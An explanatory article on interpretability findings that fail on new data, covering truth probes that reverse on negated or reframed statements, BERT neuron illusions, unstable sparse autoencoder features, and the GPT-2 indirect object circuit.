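# Interpretability findings that failed outside the prompts or data they were developed on

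## What an interpretability finding claims and how it can be tested on new data

Interpretability research studies which parts of a neural network do what, and which of its internal numbers represent which concepts. Most of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which continue a text one small piece at a time. In a typical study, researchers collect a set of prompts, record what the network computes while it processes them, and propose an explanation, such as that a certain unit responds to a certain subject or that a few components produce the answer. The prompts tend to be very similar, and often all come from one template, a sentence with slots that a script fills with different names to make hundreds or thousands of examples.

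An explanation found this way may hold for everything the model does, or only for that sentence pattern. Researchers who tested other inputs have found both, and some explanations weakened, changed meaning or flipped. Understanding those cases requires about a dozen technical terms, most of which can be explained with one example, a detector of true statements about cities.

### From tokens to a prediction

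Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. A transformer first turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers called its embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result back to them, and the running total for each token is called the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. All the numbers a network computes along the way are called its activations.

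Attention heads and feed-forward blocks do the adding. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. In "The city of Paris is in", for example, a head can move what the model has computed at "Paris" to the last word. A feed-forward block works on each position separately, and a neuron is one unit inside it. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token. Researchers often summarize a prediction as a logit difference, the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. If "France" scores 12 and "Italy" scores 9, the logit difference is 3.

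### Probes, circuits and other findings

A model can spread one concept over many of those 4,096 numbers, so researchers look for a direction, which is a vector of weights for adding the activations into one total that they take to represent the concept. With a direction for truth, the total would be high for "The city of Paris is in France" and low for "The city of Paris is in Japan".

A common way to find a truth direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023) created the city sentences in *The Geometry of Truth* by filling the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong countries. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on 1,116 such statements, using the activations *h* at the closing full stop. The probe computes *p* = σ(*w*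 · (*h* − μ)), where μ is the average activation over the training statements, the learned weight vector *w* is the truth direction, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1.

A probe for truth can be graded by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field's methods, that a good score shows the property can be read from the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

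One way to test whether a model uses a direction is to change its activations along that direction. Researchers can do this by adding a steering vector *v* to the activations *h* while the model runs, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. Marks and Tegmark took the difference between the average activations of true and false statements about cities and added it while LLaMA-2-13B was judging false statements about Spanish vocabulary. This moved the model's answers 77% of the way to those it gave for true statements. A direction from an ordinary probe trained on the same city data moved them only 13% of the way, although the two directions classified the vocabulary statements about equally well.

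To ablate a component, researchers replace its output with an uninformative value, such as its average over many prompts. If ablating one head cuts the logit difference between "France" and "Italy" from 3 to 0.5, the answer depends heavily on that head. With enough of these tests, researchers can narrow a model down to a circuit, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines as a sparse subgraph of the model's components and connections that is responsible for a given behaviour. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a circuit from GPT-2 medium, an older OpenAI model, in which a small set of heads and feed-forward blocks completes "The official language of France is" with "French". Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model when everything else is ablated. Researchers often report it as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, with 1 as the ideal.

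Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network, to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the list of activations, which would mean about 65,000 to 525,000 features for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the Paris sentence, one feature for France and another for place names might be active, with nearly all the rest at zero.

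### Four tests of one probe

Suppose a researcher has a probe for true statements about cities and wants to know how far to trust it.

The easiest test uses new examples from the same template. Poulis and colleagues held out 478 of their 1,594 city statements, and the probe classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct onward. These statements are held out only in a narrow sense, because they share their sentence pattern, subject and type of error (a wrong country) with the training statements.

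A harder test keeps the facts and changes the wording. Strictly, that means a paraphrase, such as "France is the country where you will find Paris". Poulis and colleagues made a smaller change, leaving each statement intact but putting "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. On the wrapped city statements, the original probe's performance dropped sharply in some layers and not in others. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered the sentences themselves with typos, translation into French and Spanish, and the inverted word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. On a set of simple statements, including some about cities, their probes began at 0.96 or above and got worse as the text became less like ordinary writing. Because they trained a new probe on each altered version, the drop shows that truth had become harder to read from the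 model's activations, but it doesn't measure how well an existing probe works on new wording.

A researcher can also test a finding on a new topic, such as animals instead of cities. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trained four kinds of classifier on all but one of their topics and tested them on the missing one. The four kinds averaged between 84.8% and 94.6% accuracy on the missing topic, so the finding held up. Training on several topics, each with both negated and plain sentences, probably helped.

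The remaining thing to vary is the situation in which the statement occurs. For the city probe, this could be a game in which the model has agreed to give wrong answers about geography. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, ran a similar test on Google's Gemma 3. They fitted a factuality direction to yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" with no conversation before them, and it cleanly separated right from wrong answers to held-out questions. They then added a short exchange before the questions, in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model gives flipped answers. After this exchange, wrong answers scored as more factual than right ones along the same direction.

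The team then refit the direction with opposite-day examples included, which should have fixed the problem. They replayed two role-play conversations to the model, one about its consciousness and one that starts with chakras and ends with the model describing itself as a god. Scores on general questions stayed roughly the same, but the direction reversed again on questions about the conversation's topic.

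Tests with new wording, subjects or situations are out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, because their examples come from a different source than the data used to develop the finding. Which tests count as OOD depends on that development data. Someone who trains on sentences from ten templates and holds back a random tenth of them is still running a held-out test, though a broader one.

### How a perfect score can mislead

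A probe can pass a held-out test perfectly and fail an out-of-distribution (OOD) test because two explanations fit the development data equally well. In a dataset of statements about cities, true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" pair names that often occur together, while false statements pair names that seldom do. A probe that detects familiar pairings will therefore give the same results on this data as a probe that detects truth. Familiarity is then a spurious feature, meaning a property that accompanies the target concept in the development data but not elsewhere.

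Adding the word "not" is enough to distinguish the two. The following table gives invented scores for a probe that responds to familiar pairings and to nothing else important.

| Statement | True? | Familiar pairing? | Probe's score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | yes | yes | 0.95 |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | no | no | 0.10 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | no | yes | 0.90 |
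| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | yes | no | 0.05 |

A researcher who tests the probe only on sentences without "not" gets an AUROC of 1, and adding another thousand cities will not change it. On the two negated sentences the AUROC is 0, because the false one gets the higher score. Over all four sentences it is 0.5, the same as guessing, which hides that the probe consistently scores the true sentence higher without "not" and lower with it.

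The real numbers are close to the invented ones. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text was +0.85 for plain city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. The negative correlation makes sense because the model rates "France" as the country most likely to follow "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. The probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on plain city statements was near-perfect on held-out examples from layer 4 onward, but its AUROC on the negated versions was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, before recovering in the middle layers.

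It is less certain which feature such an early-layer probe picks up, and it may not be the likelihood of the text. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings, and found that these probes did well on some true/false datasets but worse than chance on others. They concluded that the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

### What counts as failure

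Whether the negated cities refute a finding depends on what the researcher claimed. A dataset-relative claim says that a component plays a role on a stated set of inputs, such as "On sentences of the form 'The city of X is in Y', a direction in layer 4 separates true from false." A general claim says that the component plays the role wherever the behaviour or concept occurs, such as "Layer 4 has a direction for truth." The negated cities refute the general claim but not the dataset-relative one. The same issue arises for circuits. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers define a circuit relative to one behaviour, one metric and one contrast between inputs, so the result often depends on the dataset. Researchers disagree about how general a claim ought to be. They also disagree about when a finding in one model carries over to another, a separate question that *Toward a Theory of Generalizability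 in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) takes up.

The most obvious way a general claim can fail is that the effect weakens or disappears on new data. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" and tested it on lists of five cities, where its AUROC was 0.57. A probe they trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so truth was still readable there, but along a different direction. Whether 0.57 is a failure depends on the threshold. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which tests probes on negated statements, counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation. A fall from near 1 to 0.57 would count as success by that standard, so it is better to look at the scores before the verdicts.

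A lie detector whose sign reverses on new data (an AUROC near 0) is worse for its users than one that flags statements at random (an AUROC of 0.5), because it passes lies and flags true statements. Reversals can also be partial. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.28 for a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying and tested on other kinds of true and false statements.

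A change of meaning occurs when the component still responds strongly on the new data, but to something other than what its label describes. After the opposite-day result, Lampinen and colleagues reasoned that their first "factuality" direction might track the answer the model treats as the correct behaviour, which in ordinary conversation happens to be the factual one.

A circuit can also outperform the model it is meant to explain. If the full model's logit difference is 3 and the circuit's, on its own, is 4.5, the circuit's faithfulness is 4.5/3 = 1.5. A faithful circuit has to reproduce what the full model does, and this one leaves out whatever lowers the full model's logit difference. Its score is as far from the ideal of 1 as a score of 0.5.

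## Neurons and simplified models whose interpretation held on one dataset only

An early, well-documented case of a component whose meaning changed on new data comes from BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. BERT reads a whole sentence at once and converts it into vectors, which programmers can use to sort or compare sentences. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examines whether single numbers in such a vector have a meaning that people can recognize.

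"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" ran the model on a large set of sentences and examined the ones that activated a given neuron most strongly. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940 or the band Queen signing a record contract in 2010. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who had only the Quora data would have called 221 a song-title neuron, and a held-out sample of Quora questions would probably have confirmed it.

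"Neuron" means something slightly different here than in the previous section. BERT puts a special token in front of every sentence, and the team used the 768 numbers at that token after the last layer as the sentence's embedding. Neuron 221 is one of those numbers.

### The blinded test

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team embedded 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, 203,736 from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 from online novels. Annotators saw ten sentences at a time, all from one corpus, and noted any property that several sentences shared, such as subject, length or a recurring phrase.

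Each of these sets held ten sentences. Some held the highest-scoring sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some held the highest-scoring sentences for a random direction (a vector of random weights over all 768 numbers), and the rest held sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not how the team had chosen the sentences.

| How the team chose the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern, on average |
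|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on one neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The gap between the top two rows and the bottom one shows that the annotators were mostly seeing real patterns. But random directions did as well as neurons. Nothing in BERT's training singles out a random direction, so a clear pattern among its top ten sentences isn't evidence that the model uses that direction to represent the pattern. The same kind of pattern is no stronger evidence for a neuron.

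The patterns also changed with the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. That figure is rough because the 25 neuron sets include only five from Quora, eight from the question-answering data, and six each from Wikipedia and the novels. Both annotators saw a pattern in only three of the six sets from the novels.

### Why the meaning changed with the corpus

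If an embedding had two numbers instead of 768, each sentence would be a point on a map, and neuron 221 could measure how far east that point lies. Quora questions might fill the south and Wikipedia passages the north, with similar sentences close together within each region. If questions about songs sat at the eastern edge of the south and passages about dated events at the eastern edge of the north, the neuron would look like a song detector on Quora and a date detector on Wikipedia, even though east need not correspond to any concept.

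The team found support for each part of this explanation. A linear classifier could tell the four corpora apart from their embeddings with high accuracy, so the corpora occupy different regions. To measure how closely a neuron's top sentences resemble a natural neighbourhood, the team compared the distances among them with the distances to their nearest neighbours in the full space. This overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. Both values are small, and the difference is statistically clear when the corpora are taken together (p = 0.0004) but weaker in the two Wikipedia-based corpora (p = 0.09 and 0.064). Some patterns may also have come from the annotators, whose averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

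The illusion persisted when the team removed the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest, and then the furthest 10%, so outliers alone don't seem to explain it. They did have a large effect on which sentences ranked highest. On Quora, the furthest 1% took 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons.

The map also helps explain the paper's distinction between global, dataset-level and local concepts. Music would be a global concept if sentences about it became more common as one went east from any starting point. It would be a dataset-level concept if that were true in the south, among Quora questions, but not in the north. It would be a local concept if the song questions only formed a cluster, with no direction along which they steadily increased. For a dataset-level concept, a claim limited to that dataset is therefore true, but the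 same claim made in general is false. Reading the top ten sentences isn't enough to tell the three apart, since a cluster at the edge of the map produces as neat a list as a real trend.

The team sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, cut it into five equal groups, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. A random ordering of five groups would pass this test 1.7% of the time. In any single corpus, between 22.7% and 29.6% of the neuron-word pairs passed. Only 1.9% passed in all four, but this is still far above chance, because the 1.7% rate is for one corpus and a random ordering would pass in four independent corpora less than once in ten million tries. So some directions in BERT appear to be global. However, the words involved were mostly very common ones such as "can", "is" and "that", which are much less specific than a concept like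 song titles.

The study covers one model and, apart from an informal look at layers 2 and 7, only its final layer. It also uses one vector per sentence, so it can't show how neurons behave at individual words.

### Neurons in later studies

A text corpus covers only a small part of the inputs BERT could receive. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) constructed artificial inputs for 924 BERT neurons by adjusting each input step by step until the neuron's activation stopped rising. These inputs, which did not have to correspond to any word, produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the most effective real word for each neuron. The team concluded that labelling a neuron with its strongest word misses most of what it encodes. This may be too harsh a standard, because the artificial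 inputs lie in a different part of the input space from real words and no ordinary text would produce them. A label that held for all real text would be good enough for most purposes.

Neurons with several meanings also occur in newer models. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, describes a neuron in Google's small Gemma 3 270M that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The neuron still scored 0.93 on an automated interpretability test, so a high score for one description does not rule out a second meaning.

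*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that raise the probability of one particular next token should behave alike in any context. Its prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Two is a weak check, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest responses all came from one kind of writing. *NeuronScope* (2026) applies the 2021 lesson by collecting examples from both chat logs and web pages before generating explanations, and by counting how many distinct concepts each neuron has.

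### Simplified models that matched only on familiar data

The accuracy of a verbal label such as "song titles" is hard to measure. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) used explanations that run as programs, so they could measure where an explanation's behavior differs from the model's.

The main task was to predict which closing bracket fits a sequence, such as ")" after "( [ ] { }". The team trained small two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. In the trained models, the first layer seemed to calculate how deeply nested each position was, and the second seemed to use that depth to find the most recent bracket still open.

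An attention head compares a vector at the current token, the query, with a vector at each earlier token, the key, and reads mostly from the tokens whose keys match best. Researchers often try to understand a head by reducing these vectors to a few dimensions and plotting them. Friedman's team put the reduced vectors back into the second layer and ran the model with them. In one version they used singular value decomposition (SVD) to keep only the few dimensions along which the vectors vary most. In another they grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. They fitted both to 1,000 training sequences. A third version, which the team called one-hot attention, needed no data. It kept the original vectors but made the head read only from its best match.

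Four dimensions seemed to explain the head on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, where they were enough to give the same prediction as the full model almost every time. On sequences with unfamiliar patterns, the simplified versions often gave different answers from the full model, which was still almost perfect. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the full model got about 75% right, and a version with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the full model often succeeded. The reduced vectors seem to preserve coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lose the finer differences that the model needs for unfamiliar cases.

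One-hot attention, by contrast, slightly overestimated the full model's accuracy on the deeper nesting, as a circuit whose faithfulness exceeds 1 would. The full model sometimes found the right bracket there but also gave weight to others, and one-hot attention removed that extra weight. The two matched on every other test.

For a second task, closer to practical use, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java code, then simplified one attention head at a time and tested the models on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on the other languages. Deeper nesting made no noticeable difference on this task, perhaps because real code contains many other clues to which bracket comes next. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest for closing brackets and for names that had already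 appeared in the function. For repeated names, simplifying one head cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unfamiliar language. That head seems to copy earlier text by finding a previous occurrence and reading what came after it.

The data used for the simplification may be part of the problem, and the team expects that including unfamiliar examples would narrow some gaps. It might not close them all, because SVD keeps what varies most, and a feature that varies little can still matter in rare cases. The team compares the problem to early research on the retina, which used bars and grids as stimuli. Those experiments could not have revealed that some retinal neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background.

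These were small models, and the team simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit at once would make the differences larger, but did not test this.

### Whether sparse autoencoder features come back in another run

Researchers now often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to avoid the problem with neurons like 221. But an SAE is also fitted to a sample of activations, as Friedman's simplifications were, and its result depends on its random initialization too.

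Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 features each on a small open model, Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for both, and changed only the random starting weights. Each SAE feature has one vector that determines when it switches on and another that determines what it adds to the reconstruction. The researchers paired the features of the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both kinds of vector gave the same pairing with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

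Some features that appeared in only one run still had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a test of explanations where the average was 0.72. The most similar feature in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. An interpretable feature can therefore be an accident of one training run. However, an older type of SAE, which penalizes the total size of the feature activations, was more consistent, and so were SAEs that trained for longer.

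Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reported a more optimistic figure in *Position*, a consistency score of 0.80 with suitable design choices. This doesn't contradict the 42%, because their score is an average correlation between paired features, while Paulo and Belrose counted how many pairs passed a threshold.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed picture so far in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature in one SAE had a similar feature in the others. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. Most appeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group appeared in almost none.

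Removing the stable features also harmed the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio the team chose because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to surface details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

The unstable features did not reappear individually, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. For many of the features that vanish, the information may therefore still be present in the next run but divided differently among its features.

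The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the same features would be found again. The researchers also prove that features converge as data grows if, among other conditions, there is a single best set of features to find. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right about the turned axes, that condition fails for some features.

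### Whether features keep their meaning on new text

All these comparisons use one source of text for every run, but changing the source can change which concepts an SAE finds. The forum post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* looked for the refusal direction, which is tied to whether a model declines a request, in a small chat model from the Qwen family. SAEs trained on web text couldn't express this direction as a small combination of interpretable features. An SAE trained on chat data did better, though the post calls its results preliminary. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) describes the opposite risk, that SAEs trained on text unlike the model's own training data often pick up quirks of that text, which it calls "Fake Features". It proposes training SAEs on text generated by the model itself.

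A feature that appears in all 96 runs could still have the wrong label, just as neuron 221's apparent meaning changed although the neuron was the same. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats every description as a hypothesis that needs its own tests, and the right test depends on the label. For example, a feature labeled as a grammatical construction should still activate when the vocabulary changes, but a feature labeled as a particular word need not.

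*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that supposedly detect reasoning. A language model writes text that contains no reasoning but might switch the feature on, and paraphrases real reasoning to see whether the feature switches off. Small edits can have large effects on other SAE features too. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many of the features that were active for the noun alone, although the phrase still refers to the same kind of thing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found that features used to distinguish questions a model can answer from those it can't transferred unevenly to new subjects.

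In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether features respond to new text similar to the text that activates them. They gave a language model examples of text that activated a feature, without describing the feature, and had the model write ten similar passages. A feature's sensitivity is the share of those passages that activate it. In a sparse autoencoder with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had a high interpretability score. Of these, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth.

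Tian and colleagues checked whether the generated passages were poor imitations by showing people passages that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with real examples and controls. The judges rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, close to the 83% for real examples.

About 94% of the interpretable features held up by the looser standard, which is better than the BERT results would suggest. The test was fairly easy because the new passages closely resembled the old ones. It also left out nearly 80% of the sampled features because they were too rare or stopped responding to their own examples once the team shortened them. Across seven types of SAE, average sensitivity fell as the SAEs grew wider. One known cause is that a general feature, such as one for mathematics, can fail to activate when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, takes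 its place.

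## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small on altered prompts

The best-known explanation of a whole behaviour in a language model covers a single kind of sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the circuit of attention heads that produces this answer. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), this circuit is the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic model, and researchers use it more than any other to check methods for locating important components. Because it is so widely used, researchers have also tested it on many inputs that Wang's team did not consider.

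### The task and the proposed algorithm

Mary, the recipient, is the indirect object of the sentence and John, the giver, is its subject, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang's team generated prompts from 15 templates, filling them with English first names from a list of 100 and with common places and objects. Either person can come first in the opening clause. Over 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small's logit for the recipient was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the giver, and the recipient's logit was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

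The team proposed that the model solves the task in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The algorithm doesn't use what John gives or any other information in the sentence about the two people. According to the team, 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry it out, each at one position in the sentence.

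| Class of head | Number | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | looks back to the first "John" and signals that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token | 2 | word after the first "John" | copies information about "John" one word along |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | uses that copied information to find the first "John", and sends the same kind of signal |
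| S-Inhibition | 4 | last word | picks up the signal and steers the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover | 3 | last word | copies the name it attends to into the prediction |
| Negative name mover | 2 | last word | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | last word | does little normally, but replaces the name movers if researchers ablate them |

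Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on an ordinary prompt but replaced the head's output along one path with its output on a matching prompt with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". If the logit difference fell sharply, that path had carried information about the repeated name. They also checked whether the heads did what their labels describe. For example, when they simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

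The S-Inhibition heads send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the place where it first occurred. The team separated them by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which one or both signals were wrong. The logit difference was roughly 2.31*P* + 0.99*T*, where *P* is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it points to the other name, and *T* is 1 if the name signal is for the right name, 0 if it is for an unrelated name and −1 if it is for the other name. With both signals reversed, the model preferred John about as strongly as it had preferred Mary. The position signal has the larger effect, so the heads mostly pass on where the repeated name first occurred and, to a lesser extent, which name it is.

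Wang's team also used the three-name prompts to test the circuit on its own, replacing the output of every other head with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. These averages preserve the sentence's grammar but remove the information that a name has been repeated, which averages over ordinary IOI prompts would have kept. The choice of replacement values affects which heads seem to matter. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that with a common alternative, which swaps similar tokens one for one, a standard ranking of heads by effect would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26. With three-name prompts, one of them ranks second.

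### How the circuit did on its own templates

Wang and colleagues set three tests for a circuit, the first of which was faithfulness. Their circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's value.

The second test, completeness, checks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. The team removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results, which should stay close whichever heads are removed. They added this test after finding, to their surprise, that ablating all three name movers reduced the model's logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. The circuit and the model stayed close when the team removed random sets of heads or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the sets that would make the two differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09,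 or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what the circuit was missing.

The third test, minimality, checks that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. Every head passed, though the smallest effects were only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the model's. It did much worse on completeness tests that removed random heads or whole classes of heads. Two circuits can therefore match a model about equally well on the usual prompts but make different predictions when heads are removed.

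There is also some evidence that the heads have the same roles on other data. Wang's team gave the model sequences of random tokens, each repeated once, and measured where every head attended. The two previous token heads had the highest scores for attending to the preceding token, and two of the induction heads ranked in the top five for the induction pattern. Two of the three duplicate token heads were in the top three for finding an earlier copy of the current token. The third did not show up in this test. On ordinary web text, it mostly attends to the current token itself, unless that token is a repeated name. Most of the heads they checked therefore kept their individual roles well beyond the 15 templates, but this doesn't show that the heads combine in the same way on other prompts.

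### Prompts in which both names repeat

If the model discards repeated names, a prompt that repeats both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence about the recipient, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to". The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the giver above the recipient on 23.4% of prompts instead of 0.7%. When they inserted the same kind of sentence about the giver as a control, the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the drop.

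The test supports the claim that GPT-2 small relies on repetition, but the three-step algorithm, taken literally, should do worse than the model did. Both names occur twice, so step 2 discards both and step 3 has nothing to output, yet the model preferred the right name on about three-quarters of the prompts. The team noted that the S-Inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their analysis did not cover. They also acknowledged that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

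This experiment measured only the full model. Nainani and colleagues (2024) also measured the circuit, on two variants called DoubleIO and TripleIO. The recipient (the indirect object, or IO) occurs twice in DoubleIO and three times in TripleIO, while the giver still occurs twice in both. On DoubleIO, the algorithm lists Mary, John, Mary and John, then discards both names, as it also does on TripleIO. A softer version, in which each repetition counts a little more against a name, would do even worse on TripleIO. Mary is repeated most there, so this version should output John, although the correct answer is Mary.

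| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness (circuit ÷ model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model's preference for the recipient weakens with each repetition but on average remains. The circuit's logit difference hardly changes, and on TripleIO it is slightly higher than on the original prompts. So the circuit does well on prompts where its algorithm should fail, and it outperforms the model it is supposed to explain. Wang's team measured a lower logit difference for the full model, 1.23, with just one extra mention of the recipient, so the size of the drop probably depends on how the prompt repeats the name.

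### S2 Hacking

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's good performance to the way they had isolated it. They call the mechanism S2 Hacking, after S2, the label for the second mention of the subject (the second "John").

The circuit consists of heads at particular positions, and it includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John". This is enough on the original prompts, because "John" is the only name that repeats. On a DoubleIO prompt, the same heads can also detect a repetition at the second "Mary". When researchers isolate the circuit, they ablate every path outside it, including those from these heads at the second "Mary".

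The rest of the circuit then works as usual. The S-Inhibition heads get a repetition signal for John but none for Mary, so they steer the name movers away from John, and the name movers copy "Mary". A third mention of Mary makes no difference because the ablation removes the signal from that repetition too.

Nothing blocks these signals in the full model, so the S-Inhibition heads attend to both repeated names, as Wang's team had already seen, and the preference for Mary weakens. The isolated circuit does better on the task because the ablation has removed the information that makes the task hard. Its score on TripleIO is therefore not evidence that GPT-2 small has a robust way of finding the recipient.

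### Whether the circuit generalized

The same experiments also support a more favourable conclusion. Nainani and colleagues traced which heads and connections the model uses on the new prompts, and found all of the circuit's nodes in both variants, along with 92% of its edges on DoubleIO and 85% on TripleIO. The main difference was some additional connections feeding into the same heads. Nainani and colleagues concluded that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well, because the model did not need a separate set of components for prompts with more repetitions.

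This result could easily have been different, but it only concerns which parts the model uses. The original explanation also included an algorithm, which cannot produce an answer on these prompts, and a faithfulness score, which went from 0.895 to 2.586. The 2022 circuit is therefore a good guide to which heads to inspect when GPT-2 small reads a new sentence of this sort, but using it to predict the model's confidence on TripleIO would give an answer that is wrong by a factor of more than two.

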